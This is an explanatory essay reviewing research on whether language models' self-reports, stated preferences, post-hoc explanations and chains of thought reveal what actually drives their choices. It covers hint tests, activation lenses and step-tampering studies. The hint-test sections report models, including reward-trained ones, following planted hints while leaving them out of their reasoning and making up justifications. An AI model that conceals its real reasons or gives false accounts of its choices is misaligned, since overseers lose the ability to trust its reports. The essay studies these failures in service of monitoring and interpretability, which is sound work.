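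The method revealed all seven hidden behaviours tested. Other researchers' earlier adapter, trained once on many models and then applied to new ones, always found some of these behaviours and never found others. Where it failed, over 95% of its answers described a wrong behaviour. The new method produced roughly half as many false claims. It also detected harmful behaviour that was broader than the training examples would suggest, so the models weren't just repeating those examples.

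This is good evidence that a model can contain usable information about its conduct that it doesn't give when asked, but not that models can forecast their behaviour unaided. The auditor needs the model's weights and the data it learned the behaviour from, and has to build an adapter for each model. A report such as "I switch to French" also leaves out how often the model does so.

### Preferences that predict choices but not effort

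A manager might try to find out what an agent prefers instead of asking what it will do. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving 60 giant pandas or saving some number of another species. They fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the value of each outcome varies randomly around an average *u* with a spread of σ. The probability of choosing outcome *i* over outcome *j* is

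$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \Phi\left(\frac{u_i - u_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the area under a standard bell curve up to that point. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 0.7, the model chooses the better outcome about 84% of the time. The fitted values correctly predicted 94% of choices that the researchers had held back, and no model scored below 88% on any type of outcome.

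The researchers then tested whether models would work harder for the outcomes they ranked highly. Each model wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, supposedly for a competition. The researchers told the model that if its text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of its ranking. Three language models then compared a text written for a high-ranked outcome with one written for a low-ranked outcome, without knowing which was which.

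The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, and 50% was within the margin of error. A bigger difference in value between the two outcomes didn't raise that rate, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays.

| What the prompt changed | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, against one ranked low | 51% |
| Appeal to make a strong effort, against none | 77% |
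| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61% |
| Harmful cause, against no cause | 41% |

So the models could write better, and the judges could notice. The models wrote worse when the prize would fund a harmful cause, so they hadn't ignored what it was for, as they might have if they didn't believe in the sponsor. But they may have reacted that way because safety training teaches models not to help with harmful projects, not because they were weighing up the consequences. Zhou and Ackerman tested none of the most capable models, and their result can't exclude an effect of two or three percentage points. Still, the preferences predicted 94% of choices but had little or no effect on effort, so they don't work the way a strong desire does in a person.

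Other behaviour may follow preferences more closely. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary of a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, models gave donation advice and refused requests in line with their preferences, but their effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Advising someone to give to one charity over another closely resembles choosing between them in a questionnaire, much more than writing a better essay to benefit a charity does.

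### From questionnaires to games

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested how far preferences carry over from one kind of choice to another. Three open models completed 15 sets of choices that economists and psychologists use to measure concern for other people and the environment. The models also played three games against a partner whose rule they knew, one about contributing to a public good, one about averting a shared loss and one about drawing on a common resource.

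The researchers estimated each model's priorities from the value it seemed to place on outcomes. Leaving out a constant scale, their formula is

$$U = w_1\big((1-a)X + aY\big) + w_2E - w_3|X-Y|$$

where *X* is the model's own earnings, *Y* its partner's and *E* the effect on the environment. The weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ show how much the model cares about earnings, the environment and equality, and *a* is the part of its concern for earnings that goes to the partner. Suppose that contributing one token costs the model 0.6 overall and gives its partner 0.8. If only earnings matter and *a* is 0.5, contributing is worth 0.5 × (−0.6) + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1, so the model should contribute. If *a* is zero, it should keep the token.

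In the questionnaires, all three models' answers gave their partner's earnings roughly as much weight as their own. In every game, the estimated weight on the partner's earnings was close to zero. The models also gave the environment less weight than in the questionnaires. In the last round, when there were no later rounds to plan for, they consistently earned more for themselves than predicted from their questionnaire answers.

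Estimates from one game did help predict choices in the others, so the models' choices had some consistency that the questionnaires didn't capture. Perhaps the models treat a question about dividing money with someone as a request for a considerate answer, and a game as something to win, though the experiment doesn't test this.

Even explicit instructions did not affect behaviour equally across games. When the prompt told models to care only about the environment, the estimated weight they gave it was 0.99 in the game about a shared loss and 0.42 in the one about a common resource, on a scale where 1 means that nothing else matters.

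### When is a preference revealed?

Economists often trust choices more than statements because choices have consequences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that some research on "revealed" preferences in models relies on choices that have none. Their main example is a 2025 study by Gu, Wang and Han, which asked models whether sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable, then told them that they controlled a trolley and asked what they would do. The second question was more specific, but it was still hypothetical, and the models had no reason to think otherwise. When the two answers conflict, the study shows that a model answers general and detailed questions differently, but not that it acts against its stated values.

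The objection also applies to other studies. The choices in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment did not save any pandas, and the tokens in the games could not buy anything. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, found that models poorly described how they traded off diagnostic errors, but the diagnoses affected no patients. A language model receives every situation as text, so whether a choice is real or hypothetical depends on how the surrounding software uses the answer and on whether the model has reason to expect that use.

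Wang and colleagues made 20 models choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose. Models more often took the shorter version of a task when the task was tedious, such as sorting words into alphabetical order, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. This drawback lowered a question's rating by 310 points on a scale like the one used in chess, which means that models would choose an otherwise similar question without it about 86% of the time.

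These choices have a consequence because they determine what the model writes next. It is less clear whether alphabetising 160 words is a burden to a model in any further sense. The study also didn't have the models predict their choices, so it can't show whether a model would have acknowledged beforehand that it avoids giving unwelcome answers.

### When a forecast is worth having

Much of the apparent conflict between these findings arises because the models had to predict different things. Fitted values predicted very well when the next question had the same form as the earlier ones, but badly when the question changed from which outcome is better to how well the model would write. Similarly, predicting one response to one prompt is a smaller task than predicting how often a model will lie over the coming year.

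A model's behaviour in one setting may not carry over well to another either. Blandfort and Pawar had a language model write new scenarios from the descriptions of their evaluations, and measured how the models behaved in them. Behaviour in the new scenarios predicted behaviour in the original evaluations at only 0.14 on average, though the figure reached 0.56 for scenarios involving blackmail and similar harms. If small changes of wording alter what a model does, it may forecast its behaviour in a new setting poorly even when it can accurately describe how it behaves in a familiar one.

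The conclusion also depends on the baseline. A correlation of 0.24 looks useful compared with zero, but not compared with the 0.28 obtained by asking about AI agents in general. Binder and colleagues compared a model with one other model that had learned from examples of the first model's behaviour, whereas Blandfort and Pawar compared a model with the measured behaviour of many models, so a model could pass the first test and fail the second.

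The manager's best course is to run the purchasing agent in a copy of the ordering system, have someone press it to use the unlicensed supplier, and count how often it does. If that isn't possible, Blandfort and Pawar recommend using the measured behaviour of a similar model, or showing the agent the exact messages it would receive and asking how often a capable AI agent would give in. The answer will probably be more often than "never", and should predict the agent's orders at least as well as "never" would.

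## Are the reasons a model names the ones that moved its choice?

A purchasing agent orders from supplier B and, when the manager asks why, says that price mattered most. Because the agent gives this answer after placing the order, the answer can't have influenced the choice, as reasoning written beforehand can. If the agent has made many similar choices, the manager can use them to work out how much price usually counts and compare that with the agent's answer.

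### Recovering the weights from choices

In an invented example, an agent repeatedly chooses between two offers, each rated poor, medium or good on price and on delivery. When one offer is a step better on price and the two are otherwise equal, the agent picks the better offer 77% of the time. The figure is 67% when the one-step difference is in delivery instead.

Logistic regression converts such percentages into weights. It assumes that the advantages add up on the scale of log-odds, where a probability *p* becomes ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)):

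$$\ln\frac{p_A}{1-p_A} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{price}}\,d_{\text{price}} + \beta_{\text{delivery}}\,d_{\text{delivery}}$$

Each *d* is the number of steps by which A beats B, and is negative if B is better. The constant β₀ measures any tendency to choose the offer labelled A, and is zero here. The weight is ln(0.77/0.23), or about 1.2, for one step of price and about 0.7 for one step of delivery. Real pairs usually differ in several ways, so the regression finds the weights that make all the observed choices most probable.

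We can then predict new choices. If A is two steps better on delivery and B one step better on price, the sum is 1.4 − 1.2 = 0.2, and the agent should choose A about 55% of the time. If B is two steps better on delivery and one step better on price, the agent should choose B about 93% of the time.

In this last case, delivery contributes 1.4 to B's advantage and price contributes 1.2. Researchers call the attribute that contributes most the driver of the choice, which here is delivery. So the agent can be right to say that price matters most to it in general, but wrong to say that it chose B mainly for its price.

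### Naming the attribute that mattered most

Freedman and Toni applied this method to language models' choices between drugs, policies and pieces of software. Each option had four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option beat its rival on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off. The researchers tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, with and without reasoning. They estimated separate weights for each model, setting and subject from 400 problems, then tried to predict the choices in 100 others.

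The weights predicted 80% of the new choices. Giving all four attributes equal weight predicted only 69%, so the models had fairly consistent priorities. But the attribute a model named as most important was the one that drove its choices only 61% of the time. The rate ranged from 37%, for GPT-5-nano choosing software without reasoning, to 85%, for GPT-5-mini choosing policies with reasoning.

The 61% match rate is too low in one respect, because Freedman and Toni defined the driver by the option that the weights predicted. In the 20% of cases where that prediction was wrong, the driver favoured the rejected option, so a sensible reason for the actual choice counted as a mistake. If all the matches came from correctly predicted choices, the rate among those choices was about 76%.

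It is too generous in another way. If the researchers drew the attribute levels evenly at random, a given option would have only one advantage in 56% of these problems, though this would be less common among the options chosen. A model that picks an option with only one advantage has only one sensible reason to give, and can find it by reading the two descriptions.

A mismatch also matters less when two attributes count almost equally, since naming the second is then hardly a false account of the choice. The named attribute differed from the driver 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two contributions were closest, but even in the quarter where they were furthest apart, it differed 11% of the time. For this comparison, Freedman and Toni defined the driver by the option the model actually chose.

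The models didn't choose their reasons arbitrarily. When Freedman and Toni replaced a drug's durability with the symmetry of its packaging or the thickness of its label's border, the models named the replacement as a reason in at most 0.3% of cases.

They also showed each problem to the same model in a new conversation and asked it to score how decisive each attribute was. The attribute it scored highest also matched the driver 61% of the time. When the driver was defined by the actual choice, the reasons given with the choice matched it more often than the scores did, at 89% against 81% in the clearest quarter of cases. That advantage needn't come from self-knowledge, because the model in the new conversation didn't know which option it had chosen. A fairer control would tell another model the choice and ask it to guess the reason, as Nisbett and Bellows did with human observers.

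### Is the inferred driver the real one?

The driver is itself an inference, so a mismatch might mean that the model was right and the regression wrong. Freedman and Toni tested this by removing attributes. They took 314 cases in which the named attribute and the driver differed, and removed each in turn, using two methods. This is how often the model's choice changed:

| | Driver removed | Named attribute removed |
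|---|---|---|
| Dropped from the descriptions | 59% | 36% |
| Set to medium for both options | 60% | 31% |

When the model's stated reason and the regression disagreed, the regression was therefore the better guide to what would change the choice. But about 40% of choices stayed the same after the attribute identified by the regression was removed, perhaps because the option's other advantages were enough. Some of the changes were also noise, since across the study, two answers to the same problem differed 27% of the time when only the order of presentation or the random draw changed. Removing the attribute the model named may have had little effect beyond that noise.

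The regression might also be too simple, because it applies one set of weights to hundreds of problems. Safety might affect a model's choice only when a drug is very unsafe, and a single weight would blur this. Freedman and Toni therefore tried a more flexible method that estimated a separate probability for each combination of differences. It picked the same driver as the regression about 93% of the time. The models' stated reasons matched its drivers 60% of the time, so the regression's simplicity doesn't explain the mismatch.

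I think these tests justify concluding that the inferred driver usually influences the choice, and usually more than a stated reason that conflicts with it. It doesn't fully explain any single choice, and neither does any other single attribute when several helped an option win.

### Preferences that researchers put there

A model's priorities are easier to check when researchers have chosen them. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented preferences for 100 characters and trained two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, on the characters' choices. Macbeth, for instance, was buying a flat. The researchers gave each of five attributes of the flats, such as floor area and ceiling height, a random weight between −100 and 100, so he was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones and the models couldn't guess his preferences from common sense.

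The models saw 50 of each character's choices but never the weights the character gave to each attribute. They then made new choices for the characters. The weights that logistic regression estimated from these choices correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 and 0.87, which showed that the models had learned the preferences well. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they weighed each attribute, without stating a choice that they could have used as a clue.

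In a second round of training, the researchers showed the models accurate reports for some characters and tested them on the others. They also tested the models on 100 new characters, whose preferences the models had to supply themselves. These are the correlations between the weights the models reported and the weights they used:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Taught preferences, before training on reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
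| Taught preferences, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Models' own preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Models' own preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models, which hadn't learned the characters' preferences, gave reports that correlated with the taught weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. The accuracy in the first row therefore came from what the models had learned. The last two rows show that training on reports improved reports of preferences that nobody had taught the models. But Plunkett and colleagues tested only choices between options with listed attributes, so a model trained this way might be no better at explaining why it refused a request.

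A correlation of 0.75 doesn't by itself show that a model knew how much each attribute counted. If the weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, a report that gave only their direction, such as +1 for every attribute Macbeth likes and −1 for every one he dislikes, would correlate with them at 0.87.

Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models were introspecting. Training on Macbeth's choices may have taught them that Macbeth likes low ceilings, and they could use this fact both to choose for him and to describe him. In that case, they could report his weights without examining how they made any decision. The improvement for new characters may simply reflect common knowledge. If a model uses such knowledge to decide which breakfast cereal Jean Valjean would prefer, the same knowledge will help it guess his weights. Another model might guess them equally well, but the researchers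 didn't test this.

### Why the two results are compatible

Plunkett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 after training when they asked for general weights, while Freedman and Toni found a 61% match when they asked what decided one particular choice. These figures measure different kinds of self-knowledge. The purchasing agent in the invented example could report its weights of 1.2 and 0.7 perfectly and still name price as the reason for a choice to which delivery had contributed more.

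A correlation can also be high when the reported weights are only nearly right. An agent that reports weights of 60 for price and 55 for delivery, when the true weights are 55 and 60, is close on both but wrong about which is larger. Plunkett and colleagues' models also scored higher for correctly reporting whether a character liked high ceilings. In Freedman and Toni's problems, more of any attribute was always better, so the models did not have to work out the direction of a preference.

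Freedman and Toni also didn't train their models to explain themselves. Such training might raise the 61%, but neither study tested this. A manager can reasonably put more trust in "I generally care about price more than delivery" than in "price decided this order", especially if both offers had several advantages.

### Explaining a sum

Researchers can also look for a model's reasons in its activations. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which the method a model described for doing addition had little to do with how it reached the answer. For example, a model might get 95 for 36 + 59 by estimating the total roughly and calculating the last digit separately, then explain that it added the units and carried the one.

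The addition example shows that a fluent and correct method is poor evidence of the process behind an answer. It doesn't show that the model lacks any information about how it works. When a teacher asks "how did you get that?", a pupil is usually expected to show a method that proves the answer right. If the model treats the question as a request for such a method, carrying the one is a good reply, and it is false only as an account of how the model did the calculation. Addition is also a routine task that a model can complete in a single pass, and people can't describe most of their own routine processing either, such as how they recognise a friend's face. The example leaves open whether a model can report the considerations in a less routine decision.

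### Planting a thought

Researchers can also plant something in a model's activations and see whether the model can report it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, adapted an earlier test of this kind for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They told the model that someone might have implanted a thought and asked what it noticed. They also wrote the start of its reply, which said it had detected a thought, and left the model to name it.

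The model's most likely answer was "elephant" without any intervention. When the researchers added the pattern for "lightning" to the model's activations for the user's message, it named lightning. Across 100 concepts, it named the added concept in most trials.

A sceptic can say that the model named an elephant without detecting anything. The researchers had written the claim of detection themselves, so the model only had to fill in a word, and they had made "elephant" more likely. Johansson and colleagues' participants similarly explained choices they hadn't made. To show that a model detects an inserted thought, an experiment must let it answer "nothing" and count how often it reports a thought when none was inserted.

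The planted word, "lightning", became likely only at the point in the reply that called for the name of a thought. The model could use the planted concept to answer a question about its thoughts, whether or not it noticed anything unusual about the concept.

### Which contents a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues found the pattern for "lightning" with a technique they call the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change in the activations at one layer affects what the model is disposed to say, now or later in the text:

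$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here *h* with subscripts ℓ and *t* stands for the activations at layer ℓ and token *t*, and *h* with subscripts "final" and *t*′ for those at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The average covers many positions in a thousand prompts. The model's final step turns activations into scores for tokens. Combining *J* with this step gives each token in the vocabulary a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token. At any moment only a few of these directions are strongly active, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

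The small part of each pattern that the lens can read has most of the influence on what the model reports. When the model had silently thought of soccer and the researchers replaced the soccer direction with the rugby one, its answer was "Rugby". They then split the full patterns for such concepts into the part the lens could read and the remainder. Swapping the readable part brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, about 93% of each pattern, did so in 5%.

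The same contents can affect decisions. In one test, the model saw a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, and was told that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad. Before the model answered, the lens showed words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping these words reversed the model's next choice in both cases. This result would be some evidence for a model's claim that it had switched because the last outcome was bad.

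Other influences bypass this part of the activations. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" there. The model then answered "French" when asked what language a passage was in, and "Victor Hugo" when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Its report conflicted with its behaviour, although both depended on recognising the passage's language.

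In another test, the model continued text with lines of a fixed width. It broke the lines in about the right places, so it was tracking their length, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not affect where the model broke its lines.

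An agent's preference for the first supplier on a list might work like the line length. It could influence which supplier the agent chooses without being part of what the agent draws on when asked why, so the agent would mention price instead. A direct question about the list might reveal the influence, as the question about length did. Gurnee and colleagues didn't test list order, so this is only a possibility.

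### How much the lens can tell us

The lens picks out directions that make the model say particular words, so we would expect those directions to affect its reports, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. The tests of reasoning are better evidence, because nothing in the method guaranteed that swapping "spider" for "ant" would change the model's count of the animal's legs from 8 to 6. Swaps of this kind produced the expected answer in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5.

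Gurnee and colleagues go further and liken these contents to a global workspace, a term from a theory of consciousness in which a workspace makes a few selected contents available to many separate brain processes. In another part of the *External commentary*, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long accept that some contents are specially available for report and reasoning. They are less sure that these contents form a single system, since one might become reportable because it is useful in arithmetic and another, by an unrelated route, because it is useful in fiction. If so, we could infer little about a model's explanations in one area from its ability to explain its choices in another.

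Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. He expects the lens to miss some contents and show others that aren't there, partly because many concepts don't correspond to a single token. So when the lens shows no trace of list position, that is weak evidence that the model couldn't report it.

Finding a factor with the lens doesn't show that it mattered either. "Spanish" appeared about as often when the model was continuing a passage as when it was naming the language, yet replacing the word changed only the naming. An auditor who finds "price" in a purchasing agent's activations still has to change that representation to see whether the order changes.

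## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

A chain of thought can help produce the answer it explains, unlike an explanation given on request. Someone who watches a purchasing agent compare prices and delivery times and then order from supplier B will naturally assume that the comparison led to the order.

The comparison can mislead this reader in three ways. The agent may omit something that influenced it, such as B's place at the top of the list. It may give a false justification, such as claiming that B's boxes are stronger when they aren't. Or it may write the comparison after settling on B. A single chain of thought can have all three problems, but researchers need different evidence to detect each one. To detect an omission, they must know of an influence that the text should have mentioned, while detecting reasoning written after the decision requires finding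 out when the agent decided.

Reading a chain of thought carefully isn't enough to tell whether it shows how the model reached its answer. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts look for signs of unfaithfulness in more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models. The experts attributed 42% of the chains they judged unfaithful to reasoning made up after the fact and 58% to steps that didn't properly connect with the question or the answer. The most common sign was a skipped step, but the model may have reached its answer without that step, in which case the chain would be an accurate record. The experts also judged 52% of chains unfaithful when the answer was wrong, compared with 23% when it was right, perhaps partly because it is easier to find fault with reasoning that ends in a mistake.

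### The hint test

The best-known test plants an influence, so that researchers know what a full account would mention. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say A.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C".
3. Keep only the questions on which the model switches to C.
4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint as an influence.

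If 100 questions produce 40 switches, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those, the score is 25%. The third step excludes cases where the hint had no effect, since accurate reasoning wouldn't need to mention it. The filter is imperfect because a model whose answers vary from run to run will sometimes switch to C by chance, and its reasoning is then correct to leave out the hint.

The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts how they biased models, for example by attributing an answer to an authority figure or by arranging the sample questions so that the correct answers formed a pattern. The models followed these cues but never mentioned them. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning of Claude models by cutting it short, adding mistakes or rewording it. The effect on the answers varied widely from task to task.

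In April 2025, Anthropic reported a hint test of two models trained to reason at length. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. For more troubling hints, including a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

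Anthropic also trained models in settings where following a wrong hint earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hint over 99% of the time, but in most of the settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often made up a justification for the wrong answer. In Anthropic's example, a model is asked what increases the risk of cancer, a hint points to fish, and the model argues at length for fish without mentioning the hint.

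The models could often answer these quiz questions without much reasoning, and copying a hint takes hardly any. Anthropic accepts that a model might be less able to leave out its real reasons when a task is too hard to do without writing them down.

### Twelve more models, and two places to look

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The models' reasoning mentioned between 40% (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 90% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of the hints that influenced their answers. This share depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. R1 was among the 12, so it scored at least slightly higher than in Anthropic's test. Anthropic's low figures are therefore not typical of reasoning models.

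How often models mentioned a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They mentioned a hint about an earlier answer only 36% of the time, and an expert's opinion 54%. Some of the variation between studies may come from differences in scoring. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases with three automatic methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

Reasoning models usually produce a long thinking text, which users may not see, and then a short final answer. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested, and searched each text for words connected with the hint.

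| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking text and final answer | 32% |
| Thinking text only | 55% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 12% |

A model can mention a hint in its thinking text but leave it out of its final answer. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the highest score in the first study, used the hint words only in its thinking text in 92.5% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B didn't use them in any of its 819 final answers. Hints that gave an expert's opinion were the exception, with the words appearing in both texts in 59% of cases.

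The figures for thinking text may be too high because the search words included "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which a model can easily use in a text of several thousand tokens without referring to a hint. On the other hand, the search misses hints that the model describes in other words. The figures also include every answer that matched a wrong hint, although the model might have made some of those mistakes without the hint.

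A model may leave something out of a short final answer without trying to hide it. Young suggests that the split is a side effect of training that rewards only the final answer, where a reference to leaked information might look suspicious. The study doesn't test this explanation, but it shows that researchers can reach very different conclusions about the same model depending on which text they read.

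### Is silence about a hint unfaithful?

The hint test counts a model's written reasoning as unfaithful if it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that this confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model's computation is spread over a huge number of small operations, so any written account of it must leave things out, but what the account includes may still be true.

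Suppose the purchasing agent's instructions include a note that the boss likes supplier B. The agent therefore looks harder for B's advantages, writes that B is cheap and well reviewed, and orders from B based on that comparison. The comparison helped produce the order, even though the agent never mentioned the note.

To test whether this happens, Zaman and Srivastava measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the written reasoning. They took the reasoning a model wrote with the hint and the reasoning it wrote without it, and combined them with the hinted and original questions. If *p* is the probability of the hinted answer, then

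$$\text{direct effect} = p(\text{hinted question, original reasoning}) - p(\text{original question, original reasoning})$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = p(\text{original question, hinted reasoning}) - p(\text{original question, original reasoning})$$

In an invented example, a model has a 10% probability of giving the hinted answer without the hint. This rises to 30% if researchers add the hint but keep the original reasoning, and to 45% if they leave out the hint but use the reasoning the model wrote when it had the hint. The hint's direct effect is 20 percentage points, and its indirect effect, through the reasoning, is 35.

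Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models on three sets of questions, using chains of thought that didn't mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, its indirect effect, meaning the part that passed through the reasoning, was reliably different from zero in every case. It was sometimes larger and sometimes smaller than the direct effect. This is good evidence for their main claim, since reasoning that never named the hint still carried part of its influence.

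Their other results are less favourable to written reasoning. When they replaced the silent chains of thought with three dots, the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings and at most 60%, so at least 40% of answers stayed the same without the reasoning. With two larger models, the answer changed at most 72% of the time.

They also sampled many chains of thought for each question and asked how often at least one of them mentioned the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor's hint, this reached about 90% with 16 samples. They take the rise as a sign that the model's reasoning involved the hint all along but didn't always have room for it. Yet if a model mentions the hint with probability *q* on each attempt, the chance of at least one mention in *k* independent attempts is

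$$1-(1-q)^k$$

With *q* at 13% and *k* at 16, the chance that at least one chain of thought mentions the hint is 89%. A model that leaves out the hint 87% of the time could therefore produce the same result. Zaman and Srivastava argue that occasional, random mentions wouldn't produce such a steady rise, but the formula shows that they would. Someone who reads a single chain of thought has only a 13% chance of learning about the hint.

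Extra samples made little difference to the small models when hints were hidden in metadata or in a pattern of black squares. By Zaman and Srivastava's reasoning, this suggests that the models' written reasoning really was unfaithful in those cases.

The language model that the researchers used to detect mentions of the hint was also unreliable. Only 36% of the chains it flagged mentioned the hint, and it flagged only 31% of the chains that did. The findings held when the researchers repeated the three-dots test and another test on chains that contained none of the hint's words. Repeated sampling is more vulnerable to false alarms, because one among 16 samples is enough to count as a mention.

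So the objection is right that leaving out the boss's note doesn't show that the written steps had no effect. But a manager who reads only about B's price and reviews will expect the agent to order from B even without the note, and may be wrong. If price and reviews did influence the order, the reasoning is faithful about them but incomplete. If the agent would have praised and ordered from whichever supplier the note named, whatever the prices, "because B is cheaper" is a false account. The hint test gives both agents the same score, so researchers also have to change the reasons the agent does mention, such as B's price.

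### Tampering with the steps

Lanham and colleagues' experiments started a line of tests that alter the model's written reasoning. Researchers can cut it short and ask for an answer, insert a mistake, or replace it with filler. If the answer stays the same, the model could reach it without the missing or damaged part, but it may still have used that part originally, since it may have had two ways to reach the same answer. If the answer changes, the text influences the answer but may still misdescribe the computation that produced it.

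In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) used a version of this test to study how difficulty affects the role of the reasoning. They took questions that Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly in at least three steps and altered one step, for example by changing a 2 to a 7 or by confidently asserting that a wrong option was right. Then they deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. The table shows how often the model ended with a wrong answer, which they counted as the error carrying through.

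| Questions | Model's normal accuracy | Error carried into the answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The written steps seem to affect the model's answer more when it finds the task harder. In school mathematics, it nearly always got the right answer even with a mistake inserted into one of the steps, usually without mentioning the mistake.

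This comparison is flawed because Jia and Mu altered numbers in the mathematics problems and wording in the others, so they also tried the missing combinations. Altered wording carried through in only 6.5% of the school mathematics cases, while altered numbers did so in 64.5% of cases from a harder arithmetic task. Within MMLU, where the format and the types of alteration were the same throughout, the rate ranged across subjects from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. Difficulty therefore explains the pattern much better than the type of alteration does.

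A model is also more likely to get a hard question wrong for reasons unrelated to the altered step. Jia and Mu found that continuations with wrong answers repeated more of the inserted wording than those that ignored it, which suggests that the model often followed the mistake. But when people checked one group of supposed cases of this from the hardest tasks, they judged that the model had ignored the altered step in 40% of them, so the true rate of following the mistake on those tasks may be lower than 41%.

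Anthropic found that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results above, because the two studies measured different things. On a hard question, a model can depend more on its written steps while disclosing less about what prompted them.

### Can a reader tell which steps mattered?

Even if the reasoning as a whole influences the answer, some steps may do much more than others. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step by having the model finish its reasoning 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it. They call the difference the step's advantage:

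$$\text{advantage} = P(\text{same final answer}\mid\text{after the step}) - P(\text{same final answer}\mid\text{before the step})$$

In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar-looking sentences doubting its work, but only the second changed its chance of reaching its eventual answer. The first said it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. The second said the error might be in the coordinates of point A, which led the model to find a sign error and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

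The researchers studied three small Qwen3 models on 180 mathematics problems, and counted a step as consequential if they were confident that it shifted the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Such steps were fairly rare. The hardest competition problems nearly always had at least one, while easier problems often had none, which fits what Jia and Mu found by a different method.

Du and colleagues then gave the reasoning to other language models and asked them which steps mattered to the answer. Capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements. A model trained for this task came close to that limit when the answer was wrong, but recovered only a small part of the available information when it was right. A reader can therefore learn something from the text about which steps mattered, but will often pick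 the wrong ones.

A step with no advantage may still contain a calculation the model needed. The model finishes its reasoning in every rerun, so if it leaves out the calculation at that step, it may do it later and reach the same final answer.

The same caution applies to another finding by Du and colleagues. In 61% of responses with its thinking mode on, the smallest model was already likely at the first step to reach the correct answer, compared with 24% with the mode off. They say that such problems are effectively solved before the response begins. But a model can be likely to reach the correct answer and still need its reasoning to get there, just as a pupil who always gets long division right still has to do the division. To test this, researchers have to stop the model and make it answer at once.

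### Reasoning that continues after the answer settles

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from an unfinished chain of thought, using two large models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They interrupted the model and made it answer, trained a probe to predict the answer from the model's activations, and used a separate language model to read the text so far and identify the answer it had reached, if any.

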